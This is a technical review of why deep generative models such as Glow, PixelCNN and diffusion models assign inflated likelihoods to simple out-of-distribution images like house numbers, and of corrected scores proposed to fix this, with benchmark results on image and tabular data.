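The *typical set* is the region where samples fall. It contains the inputs x whose surprisal, −log p(x), is within a small tolerance ε of its average, the entropy H: |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε. For the Gaussian, this set is a thin shell. On this account, house numbers have high density under the model but lie outside its typical set, like the centre of the Gaussian. The flat images in the table fit this description well. The all-black image had the highest likelihood of any input the team gave to the FashionMNIST flow, yet the flow never generates all-black images.

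This description fits trained models. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gives MNIST digits. But the picture of a shell with house numbers inside it is not literally true of every model. In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian part of the likelihood was slightly lower for house numbers, so they did not sit near the centre of the Gaussian after the transformation. They did move inwards in the constant-volume version, where nothing else could raise their likelihood.

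The account cannot explain every failure, because some outliers have ordinary likelihoods and so count as typical under the definition above. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity portraits and tested it on CIFAR-10, the likelihood histograms for the two datasets peaked at nearly the same value. The histograms also overlapped when a PixelCNN trained on clothing was tested on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters.

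The choice of the typical set is also somewhat arbitrary. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, imagine long strings of ones and zeros in which each digit is a one with probability 75%. The most probable string is all ones, but the typical set contains only strings with about 75% ones. Replacing one of those strings with the all-ones string gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability alone give no reason to prefer the typical set.

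Li and colleagues point out that the centre of the Gaussian is atypical in its distance from the centre, which is zero, but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at exactly the usual distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero. Someone has to decide which feature matters, because the density does not determine it.

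### An error too small to notice

Zhang and colleagues think the model is wrong. Nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, even over infinitely many draws. If it never would, the true density at house numbers is zero, and a flow that assigns them a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs has misestimated it.

A counting example from the same paper shows how a model can be so wrong about house numbers and still generate good pictures without ever producing one. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model takes 1% of the probability away from the normal images and spreads it evenly over the outliers. Each outlier now has probability 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, and each normal image has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model rates every outlier as more likely than every normal image, yet 99% of its samples are normal. The average surprisal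 of normal images rises by only 0.01 nats, from a base of 13.8. With 100 possible outliers instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking and raises the average surprisal by only 0.0001 nats.

Maximum-likelihood training does little to stop a model from assigning probability to images unlike those it was trained on. The loss is infinite if the model gives zero density to a training image, but it barely rises if the model puts a little probability elsewhere. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves that for any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of outliers, there is another density that matches the original on every training image and is arbitrarily high on every outlier. The two densities therefore have the same training likelihood.

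The same team tested whether flows can avoid the error. They trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows learned to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and report that it did not reduce the likelihood of the normal data. Models can therefore fit the normal data equally well without making the error, but ordinary training does not produce such models.

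This evidence is strong within its scope, but "estimation error" alone is a weak explanation. In these experiments the errors favoured simple outliers, whereas random errors would be expected to favour complicated ones about as often.

### Variety makes each image less likely

Simple images have an advantage under any model that spreads probability over many possibilities. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a density model that has learned the breeds perfectly will rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, because the same total probability is divided among 100 times as many breeds.

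Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this into a formula. If outliers come from a distribution Q and the model has density p, then

average surprisal of outliers = KL(Q ‖ p) + H(Q).

H(Q) is the entropy of the outliers, which measures how varied they are. KL(Q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits them. The same formula holds for normal data. A detector should respond to the misfit, but the density score also includes the entropy. Outliers that the model fits badly can therefore score as less unusual than normal data if they are much less varied.

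In the Glow experiments, a flow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of house numbers is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on house numbers, so its misfit is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. It fits house numbers much worse than the specialised flow does. But it averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on photographs, because photographs are more varied and that difference outweighs the misfit.

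These figures also show why the CIFAR-10 flow never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them high density. There are at most roughly 2⁶³¹⁹ plausible house-number images (2.057 × 3,072 = 6,319), and the flow gives a typical one a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹. The chance that it generates any house number is the product of the two, around 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ or less. This rough estimate treats all house numbers as about equally likely, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact exponent.

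Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood than normal images without most of them scoring above most normal images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. If the outlier's log-likelihood minus the normal image's has a positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the outlier scores higher with probability at least 1 − s²/μ². When μ is five times s, that probability is at least 96%.

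Their paper has no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The formula is an identity, so it cannot be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the misfit is so small. A model that had really learned what CIFAR-10 photographs look like could give house numbers a misfit large enough to outweigh any difference in entropy.

### Guessing a pixel from its neighbours

The best evidence about what goes wrong inside a flow comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who looked at what the individual steps learn. Each coupling step shifts and scales part of the image:

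new value = (x + t) · exp(s),

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the untouched pixels. The step adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training pushes s up. But a large s also inflates the new values, which lowers their density under the Gaussian, unless x + t is already close to zero. The flow can afford a large s only where −t is an accurate guess of x. Each halving of the guessing error is worth about one extra bit per value.

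A flow can therefore gain likelihood by predicting hidden pixels, and in most pictures the neighbouring pixels predict them very well. The team trained RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow, on FashionMNIST with the usual checkerboard arrangement, in which every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. It filled in handwritten digits as easily as clothes, although its training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where the flow only has to learn that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black. Digits and house numbers have more such patches than clothes and photographs.

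This explains why unfamiliar images keep their advantage when the volume term is removed. In an ordinary Glow, pixel values that are easy to guess produce large scales, which raise the likelihood through the volume term. A constant-volume flow has fixed scales, so the same easy guesses leave smaller remainders and raise the likelihood through the Gaussian term instead.

To test the idea, the team made the hidden pixels harder to predict. They first hid the whole top or bottom half of the image at each step, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use. The flow's first step predicted the hidden half badly, but later steps reconstructed half of a digit almost perfectly, which would be impossible from the other half alone. The first step had evidently encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next step used it. The team then devised a mask that forces information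 to pass through three steps before it can return to the same part of the image. In a separate experiment, they added a narrow bottleneck to the network that computes s and t.

| Change to RealNVP | Clothing against digits | Portraits against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None (checkerboard) | Digits rated higher | House numbers rated higher |
| Half the image hidden | Digits still higher on average, by less | House numbers still higher on average, by less |
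| Three-step mask | Clothing rated higher on average | House numbers slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | Clothing rated higher | House numbers slightly higher |

This explanation has the best causal support, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect shrank. The effect remained in the harder case, so local guessing is probably not the only cause. The experiments cover only flows with coupling steps. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones and could well use the same shortcut, but these experiments do not show that it does, and they provide even less evidence about variational autoencoders. On tabular data, whose columns usually lack this kind of redundancy, the researchers found that flows assigned higher likelihood to normal data.

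### Thin sets and single-peaked priors

Kamkari and colleagues explain the asymmetry geometrically. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. The *local intrinsic dimension* at an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change and stay within that part. A flat image can change only in colour, so its dimension is low. A photograph of a dog in long grass can vary in many more ways and so has a higher dimension.

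Their worked example is a model in three dimensions with two components. The main one, with weight 1 − δ, is a pancake that extends a distance σ in two directions and only ε in the third. The other, with a tiny weight δ, is a needle that extends σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the middle of the needle is about δσ/ε times the density at the middle of the pancake. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻³, the needle is a thousand times denser, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. If ε is smaller, δ can be smaller too, so the needle can be dense while holding a negligible share of the probability.

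A model of photographs can overrate house numbers without harming its samples, because house numbers fill such a small volume that they still receive little probability. Photographs fill a much larger volume, so a model of house numbers could not give high density to all of it without putting substantial probability there, and it would then start generating photographs.

The argument is heuristic, and it shows that such an error is possible but not why a model would make it. It applies equally well to any thin set, not just images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the findings on local pixel guessing to explain why the density is high on simple images in particular.

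Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar images to the Gaussian that flows and variational autoencoders use as their *prior*, the simple distribution that the model maps to data. A Gaussian has one peak, whereas a dataset of trousers and trainers has two clusters. A continuous map cannot split one connected region into two, so it leaves an area of fairly high density between the clusters. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow with a Gaussian prior gave an average log-likelihood of −3.25 for normal points and −4.87 for outliers halfway between the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the outliers fell to −40.11.

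The method also worked on trousers and trainers from FashionMNIST. Moving to a two-peaked prior raised the average surprisal of MNIST digits under Glow from 1,372 to 2,680, enough to make them rank as less likely than the clothes. But one of the paper's controls counts against the bridge explanation. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on trainers alone with a single-peaked prior, the surprisal of digits was still only 1,595, although a single class should need no bridge. Separating the clusters evidently raises the surprisal of digits in some other way. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the new prior had only a limited effect on Glow. The prior therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

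### Would a perfect model still fail?

Low dimension and low entropy describe how a region can have high probability density yet contain almost no samples. Local guessing explains why trained models assign high density to smooth, simple images, and a badly chosen prior may contribute. These explanations are compatible with estimation error, and they add a reason why the error would raise the density of such images rather than lower it. The typical-set account is also compatible with estimation error, as long as it refers to the typical set of the *model*, as Nalisnick and colleagues stated it.

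Researchers disagree about whether this account also applies to the data itself. Some took it to mean that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 is dense at house numbers, in which case a perfect model would fail just as Glow does. Zhang and colleagues reject this. If the source of CIFAR-10 never yields house numbers, a perfect model gives them zero density and detects every one, and no change of coordinates could raise that density above that of the normal data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, whose entropy argument allows a perfect model to fail, concede that the misfit would be infinite if the two distributions did not overlap at all, and that the finite values people observe suggest poor fit is part of the problem.

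Zhang and colleagues also argue that overlap has implausible consequences: no detector could be perfect, and a worse model could detect outliers better than the true density does. To produce a case of the second, they treated a trained Glow as the true density, drew 40,000 images from it and trained another Glow on those. The new model fitted the data worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated the images from celebrity portraits better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). Neither consequence seems a good reason to rule out overlap. If the overlap is tiny, so is the unavoidable error, and the previous section showed that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one even for two plain Gaussians.

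A perfect model of CIFAR-10 could rate house numbers as more likely than photographs even if the source of CIFAR-10 almost never produced them. Suppose the source yields a house number with probability δ. The model then needs log₂(1/δ) bits to indicate that the image is a house number, plus about 6,319 bits to describe it, if the SVHN flow's figure is near the true entropy. A photograph takes about 10,641 bits by the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10. The model therefore rates house numbers as more likely as long as log₂(1/δ) is below 4,322, which means that δ only has to exceed about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. Both entropy figures are upper limits, and better models would change the threshold, but it would remain extremely small as long as photographs have at least a few hundred bits more entropy per image than house numbers.

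So the answer depends on whether the true probability is zero or something like 10⁻³⁰⁰. No one could distinguish the two using CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, or any conceivable dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is untestable, but it is reasonable, and they are probably right that Glow's probabilities for house numbers are wrong. But a detector built on this assumption needs a model whose probabilities are accurate far beyond what data can confirm, and that accuracy barely improves the likelihood of normal data.

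### Larger flows and diffusion models

If we can learn so little about the regions that matter from likelihood on normal data, then improving that likelihood should not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity portraits and used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. The flows that fitted the portraits worst were poor detectors. Detection improved with better fit up to a point, after which the AUROC fell as the likelihood of new portraits continued to rise.

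Diffusion models generate far better images than these flows, but they have the same problem. Kamkari and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST gives higher likelihoods to MNIST digits, and they found similar inversions on colour images. Li and colleagues tested a larger system, the Diffusion Transformer (Peebles and Xie, 2023), trained on ImageNet at a resolution of 256 by 256. It works on a compressed representation of each image instead of the pixels. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates the lower bound on the log-likelihood. The model was decent at flagging photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but did extremely badly on the Describable Textures dataset, which contains patterns such as stripes.

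To see why, the team added noise to texture images and had the model remove it. With noise from as late as step 147 of 249, the model often restored the images accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. It had presumably learned to remove noise from images in general, and a regular pattern is easy to restore because the intact parts show what the damaged parts should look like.

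## Corrections to the likelihood score

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns too high a likelihood to images of house numbers, largely because those images are simple. Many researchers have kept the model and changed the score they compute from it. Every such change adds an assumption about outliers that cannot be learned from the normal data.

### Dividing by a second density

One family of scores has the form

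s(x) = log b(x) − log p(x),

where p is the model of normal data and b is a second density. A high score means an unusual input. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for outliers that follow b, so it is the best possible score if they do. Choosing b therefore amounts to choosing an outlier class, even if the designers describe it differently.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe b as a model of the background. They noticed that the likelihood of a FashionMNIST image depends heavily on its number of black pixels (correlation 0.85). Suppose an image has a background part and a meaningful part that are independent, so that p(x) is the product of their densities. If b describes the background equally well but captures little of the meaningful part, the background cancels in the ratio.

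To get such a model, they change each pixel to a different random value with probability μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and train a second network of the same design on the altered images. Both networks then score each new image, and a threshold on s determines whether it is classed as an anomaly. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for MNIST digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

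Taken literally, this score assumes that outliers are normal images with a tenth to a fifth of their pixels scrambled, but digits are not scrambled clothing. The team also trained an ordinary classifier to tell clothing from damaged clothing, which estimates the same ratio directly, and its AUROC against digits was only 0.455. The two methods should agree on inputs like those they trained on, but digits resemble neither set, so the result depends on how each network extrapolates. The score apparently works because two density models of the same design assign too high a likelihood to plain black areas by similar amounts, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared error.

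The method depends on perturbing the data in the right way. Ren and colleagues tuned μ on other outliers, such as the letters of NotMNIST, though they show that simulated outliers can also be used. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) found no way of perturbing images that works on all datasets, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that users must first discover the background statistics of their data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) retested the ratio on ResFlow, a normalizing flow, with μ fixed at 0.2. With digits as normal data and clothing as outliers, the ratio scored 0.087, whereas the raw likelihood scored 0.979.

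### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, took b from an ordinary image compressor. They had found that images with high likelihoods compress well. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was −0.9 or stronger. To check that simplicity was responsible, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at each step.

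Their score is

S(x) = [−log₂ p(x) − L(x)] / d,

where L(x) is the length in bits of the losslessly compressed image and d is the number of values in it. This is the ratio above with b(x) = 2^(−L(x)). Drawing an outlier from that b is like feeding random bits to the decompressor, so each extra bit of file length halves an image's assumed probability among outliers.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

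| Bits per value | Smooth house number (outlier) | Textured photograph (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under the flow | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Compressed file | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Corrected score S | −0.5 | −0.8 |

By surprisal alone, the photograph looks more unusual than the house number. But the flow uses 0.8 fewer bits per value than the compressor for the photograph and only 0.5 fewer for the house number, so the corrected score S ranks the house number as more unusual. If 95% of held-out photographs score below −0.6, a threshold at that value flags the house number. Serrà and colleagues also suggest flagging any input with S above zero, which means the compressor uses fewer bits than the model, but that rule would accept both images.

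The correction can fail on normal images that are smooth. A photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky might take 2.1 bits per value under the flow and 2.5 in the file. Its score of −0.4 is higher than the house number's because a trained model can save few bits over the file when the sky is plain.

Serrà and colleagues used the compressor FLIF to correct Glow's likelihood score, which raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. However, they compared the SVHN images with photographs that Glow had trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images instead of the ideal 0.5, so the corrected score partly reflects whether Glow trained on an image.

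*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.754 using held-out photographs and the PNG format. The format probably explains most of the drop, since Serrà and colleagues report 0.787 with PNG when comparing compressors. With clothing as normal data and digits as outliers, their score was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000, and nothing in the normal data indicates which format to use.

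The correction can also worsen detection where the raw likelihood works. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744 with SVHN as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on celebrity portraits and tested it on CIFAR-10, where the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224.

### Local structure and general images

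The second density, b, can also come from the normal data. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) uses a local version of PixelCNN, trained to predict each pixel from only the earlier pixels within three rows and columns of it.

On new CIFAR-10 photographs, the full PixelCNN averages 3.12 bits per value and the local one 3.25. On SVHN, both average 2.13. Using the whole image therefore saves about 400 bits on a photograph and practically none on a house number. Scoring images by the ratio of the two likelihoods amounts to assuming that outliers look like samples from the local model, which have consistent textures but no recognisable object. The full model would presumably also save bits on an outlier with familiar large-scale structure, such as a new animal photographed in the usual pose. If the local model's reach is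 too short, it fails to capture ordinary texture, and as the reach grows, the two models converge and the ratio becomes constant.

Schirrmeister and colleagues instead trained a Glow on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and fine-tuned a copy of it on CIFAR-10. The first model serves as b and the copy as p. This assumes that outliers are pictures of anything, which is more plausible than assuming they are scrambled pixels or random files. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.088 to 0.939.

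When the team replaced the general Glow with a PixelCNN++, which fits the photographs much better, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.166. If the score worked by describing outliers accurately, a better general model should have raised the AUROC. The drop makes more sense if a bias cancels only when both models share it, as in the comparison with the classifier.

Including outliers in the second model's training data still improves detection. In another experiment, one type of brain scan was normal and three other types were outliers. The raw likelihood scored 0.533, and the ratio to the model trained on web pictures scored 0.683. The ratio to a Glow trained on all four types scored 0.783, but that Glow's training data included the types of scan the method was supposed to detect.

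Schirrmeister and colleagues also proposed a score that does not use b. Their Glow model outputs part of its code at each of three scales, and each scale contributes separately to the log-likelihood. The first two contributions mostly reflect fine detail, such as smoothness. Schirrmeister and colleagues assumed that outliers differ in overall shape, so they scored by the coarsest scale alone, which gave 0.929 on SVHN.

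### Asking whether the likelihood is ordinary

Nalisnick and colleagues turned their idea of the typical set into a test. It flags a batch of M inputs if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ | > ε,

where Ĥ is the average surprisal of the training images. To choose ε, they draw many batches of size M from held-out normal images, compute the left-hand side for each, and take the 99th percentile. Likelihoods that are unusually high now count against a batch as much as unusually low ones.

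With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with about 1% false alarms. (Serrà and colleagues list the 0.42 in a table of AUROCs, but it is a detection rate.)

Batches help because averaging the surprisals of M inputs divides the random variation by √M but preserves any consistent difference. Suppose surprisals are Gaussian, and those of outliers have the same spread but are shifted by 1.5 standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test detects 14% of single outliers, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

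Testing the average score of a batch works only if the whole batch comes from one source. If one input in a batch of ten is an outlier, the average moves a tenth as much as it would if all ten were, and the test flags only about 2% of such batches. A factory with occasional defects has to judge its parts one at a time, so the impressive results for large batches do not apply to it.

The test assumes that outliers have a different average surprisal from normal data. Even at M = 150, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like CIFAR-10's but show different classes. When Glow was trained on celebrity portraits, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average surprisal closer to Ĥ than new portraits did, so no choice of ε could have separated them.

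Bomatter and colleagues applied the test to single images and got an AUROC of 0.790 on SVHN. The test rated CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most unusual, although they are normal. CIFAR-10 is so varied that it supplied both the highest and lowest likelihoods in the experiment.

### Combining several measurements

*Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection* (Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the volume term. The method fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic's values on normal data, then adds the three log-densities for a new image and flags the image if the total is low.

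In effect, this is Bishop's rule applied to three summary statistics instead of the pixels, and it suits outliers spread evenly over the possible values of those statistics. Adding the log-densities also treats the statistics as independent, although the first is the sum of the other two. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, the method scored 0.802 on SVHN, slightly better than the typicality test.

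*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) uses several models instead of several statistics. One trains, say, five models from different random starting points and computes

mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

across them, flagging low values. The assumption is that the models will disagree about outliers. The original paper reported an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its results, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332. In their experiments the variance was about as large for normal images as for outliers.

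The failure of ensembles is not very surprising. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on entirely different sets of colour images rank images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Likelihood ratios work because models share a bias, but that bias also means the models in an ensemble differ little in how they rank images.

Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary, are above their thresholds. In their example of a pancake and a much denser needle, a point on the needle has a high enough likelihood but is rejected because it can vary in only one direction instead of two. To estimate the dimension for a flow, they compute the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images and count the directions in which the image changes appreciably.

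This rule assumes that an outlier with high density lies in a thin region. An outlier as complex as the normal images and with ordinary likelihood would pass both checks. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Bomatter and colleagues note that building the full matrix is feasible for restricted designs like Glow but not for modern continuous flows.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

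Kim and Yoon start from the formula in which average surprisal is the sum of misfit and entropy. House numbers have too little entropy, and adding random noise would increase it. If outliers from Q receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their average surprisal exceeds that of normal images from P by at least

(d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p),

which grows with σ. In their experiment with Glow, noise of about σ = 0.01, or two to three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, was enough to bring the AUROC on SVHN close to 1. But they had added it only to the house numbers, and a real detector doesn't know which images those are.

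Their method therefore lets the amount of noise depend on how unfamiliar an image looks.

1. A ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, turns every normal training image into a list of features, which the detector stores.
2. For a new image x, the detector finds λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored list.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to every pixel value. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with λ = 0.8 gets 0.08.
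4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value means an outlier.

On ten pairs of datasets, the AUROC was never below 0.92, and on SVHN against CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.026 to 0.992. But λ without the flow did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs, scoring 0.995 on SVHN. The researchers then discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, which scored 0.994. A flow measures noise strength very well, so in that version it does little more than convert λ into a likelihood.

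Kim and Yoon do not claim to surpass λ. To show that the flow can contribute, they replaced λ with simulated similarities that separated the two sets only moderately. With SVHN as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, these similarities scored 0.759 alone, and the full method scored 0.816. But the plain likelihood had scored 0.997 on the same pair, so adding the noisy similarities lost much of the separation the likelihood had provided.

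The experiments are good evidence that entropy drives the ranking. As a detector, the method depends on outliers looking different from normal data to a network trained on labelled photographs, and it is weaker when they do not. For example, it scored 0.618 with digits as normal data and rotated digits as outliers.

### Checking the noise behind an image

*Continuous flows* turn noise into images along smooth paths, with a network giving the direction at each point. Following a path backwards turns an image into a point z in noise space. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that models of this type also give simple images higher likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues keep the flow but replace the likelihood with a statistical test on z. If an image is normal, the 3,072 coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image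 provides a large sample for the test.

They check two things. The first is whether the values have the right distribution, using the Anderson–Darling statistic. With the coordinates sorted from smallest to largest, it is

A = −d − (1/d) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))],

and it grows when the mean, the spread or the shape is wrong. The point whose coordinates all equal 1, which lies at exactly the usual distance from the centre, fails this check immediately.

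The other check tests for patterns among the coordinates. It breaks z into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. The result is about 1 for independent Gaussian values and higher if a pattern such as a checkerboard dominates.

The detector converts each statistic to a percentile among held-out normal images and takes the larger percentile. If the statistics are independent, a cut at 0.975 falsely flags about 5% of normal images, because 0.975² ≈ 0.95. In practice, one sets the cut using held-out normal images, which controls the false-alarm rate even if the flow is imperfect.

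The AUROC on SVHN was 0.946, compared with 0.105 for the same flow's likelihood. With celebrity portraits as normal data, the AUROC was 0.986 on SVHN and 0.910 on CIFAR-10. The team also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow. The AUROC averaged 0.85 on these, with a low of 0.60 for changes in contrast. The team counts flagging these images as success, but many of the flags would be false alarms for a user who wants to catch only new content.

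The main reported failure involves photographs with large areas of plain background. The flow leaves these areas visible in the latent representation z even when the photograph is normal, and the Anderson–Darling test then flags the photograph as anomalous.

The method also assumes, less obviously, that outliers leave traces in the particular coordinates the network has learned. If we rotated the noise space at random after training, every image would keep its likelihood, and normal images would still map to Gaussian noise. But an outlier's coordinates would be thoroughly mixed and would look Gaussian apart from their overall size, so both checks would lose most of their power. The definition of a flow allows such a rotation, but the method works because real networks tend to preserve some of the image's layout.

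### Scores from diffusion paths

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, a detector that runs an image along a diffusion model's deterministic path from data to noise and measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. Because the model carries even outliers to roughly Gaussian noise, the endpoint reveals little, so DiffPath uses the path instead and assumes that outliers take unusual ones.

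Bomatter and colleagues report that DiffPath scored 0.999 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and celebrity portraits as outliers when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones. When they shrank the larger images instead, it scored 0.502. Enlarging makes images blurry, so the first result mostly shows that DiffPath detects blur.

### House numbers and harder outliers

The table compares results on SVHN and on harder outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data throughout. Each cell gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, followed by the AUROC of the corrected score.

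| Score | Tested by | SVHN | Harder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to model of damaged images | Kim and Yoon | 0.026 → 0.851 | Portraits: 0.635 → 0.702 |
| PNG file size | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 → 0.754 | CIFAR-100: 0.517 → 0.573 |
| Ratio to model of web pictures | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 → 0.939 | CIFAR-100: 0.517 → 0.668 |
| Coarsest scale of Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 → 0.929 | CIFAR-100: 0.517 → 0.600 |
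| Typicality of single images | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 → 0.790 | Portraits: 0.496 → 0.421 |
| Density of three statistics | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 → 0.802 | Portraits: 0.496 → 0.432 |
| Ensemble of five | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 → 0.332 | Portraits: 0.496 → 0.450 |
| Checks in noise space | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.105 → 0.946 | Portraits: 0.496 → 0.671 |
| Noise scaled by similarity | Kim and Yoon | 0.026 → 0.992 | Portraits: 0.635 → 0.983 |

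The gains on SVHN are less impressive than they look. An AUROC of 0.088 means the likelihood separates the two sets very well but in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.912. The likelihood ratio to the model of web pictures improves on 0.912 by less than 0.03. Getting the order right is still an achievement, because nobody could know to reverse the score without having seen the outliers, but a score can do so without recognising what an image shows.

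On CIFAR-100 the likelihood performs close to chance, so reversing it would not help, and the best of the three scores reached only 0.668. Serrà and colleagues note that some overlap between the classes of the two sets makes a perfect score impossible, but that can hardly explain the whole shortfall. The one large gain on a harder set, in the last row, comes from features that a classifier learned from labelled photographs, and Kim and Yoon did not test that method on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

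The same pattern appears outside images. Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. Their likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 but tended to work worst on the new classes most closely related to the known ones.

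## Density scores on tables and on learned features

The inverted likelihoods described so far come mostly from models of raw images. Many anomaly detectors work on tables, where each row is a payment, a patient or a machine and the columns hold a few dozen measurements. On tables, the uncorrected likelihood is a good score. It can also do well on images if the model is fitted to features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, although the result then depends heavily on the network.

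### The plain likelihood on 47 tables

Kirichenko and colleagues had tried flows on only two tabular datasets, and the likelihoods of normal rows and outliers overlapped a good deal. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark collection, so they could not pick favourable ones. They trained on half of each dataset's normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the outliers. Their model was NICE, an early normalizing flow whose steps shift values but never rescale them.

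They compared the flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on neural networks. The table shows the flow and some of the others. Local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. DRL and ICL are neural networks designed for tabular data.

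| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank out of 14 | Datasets where it ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 6% |
| DRL | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 26% |
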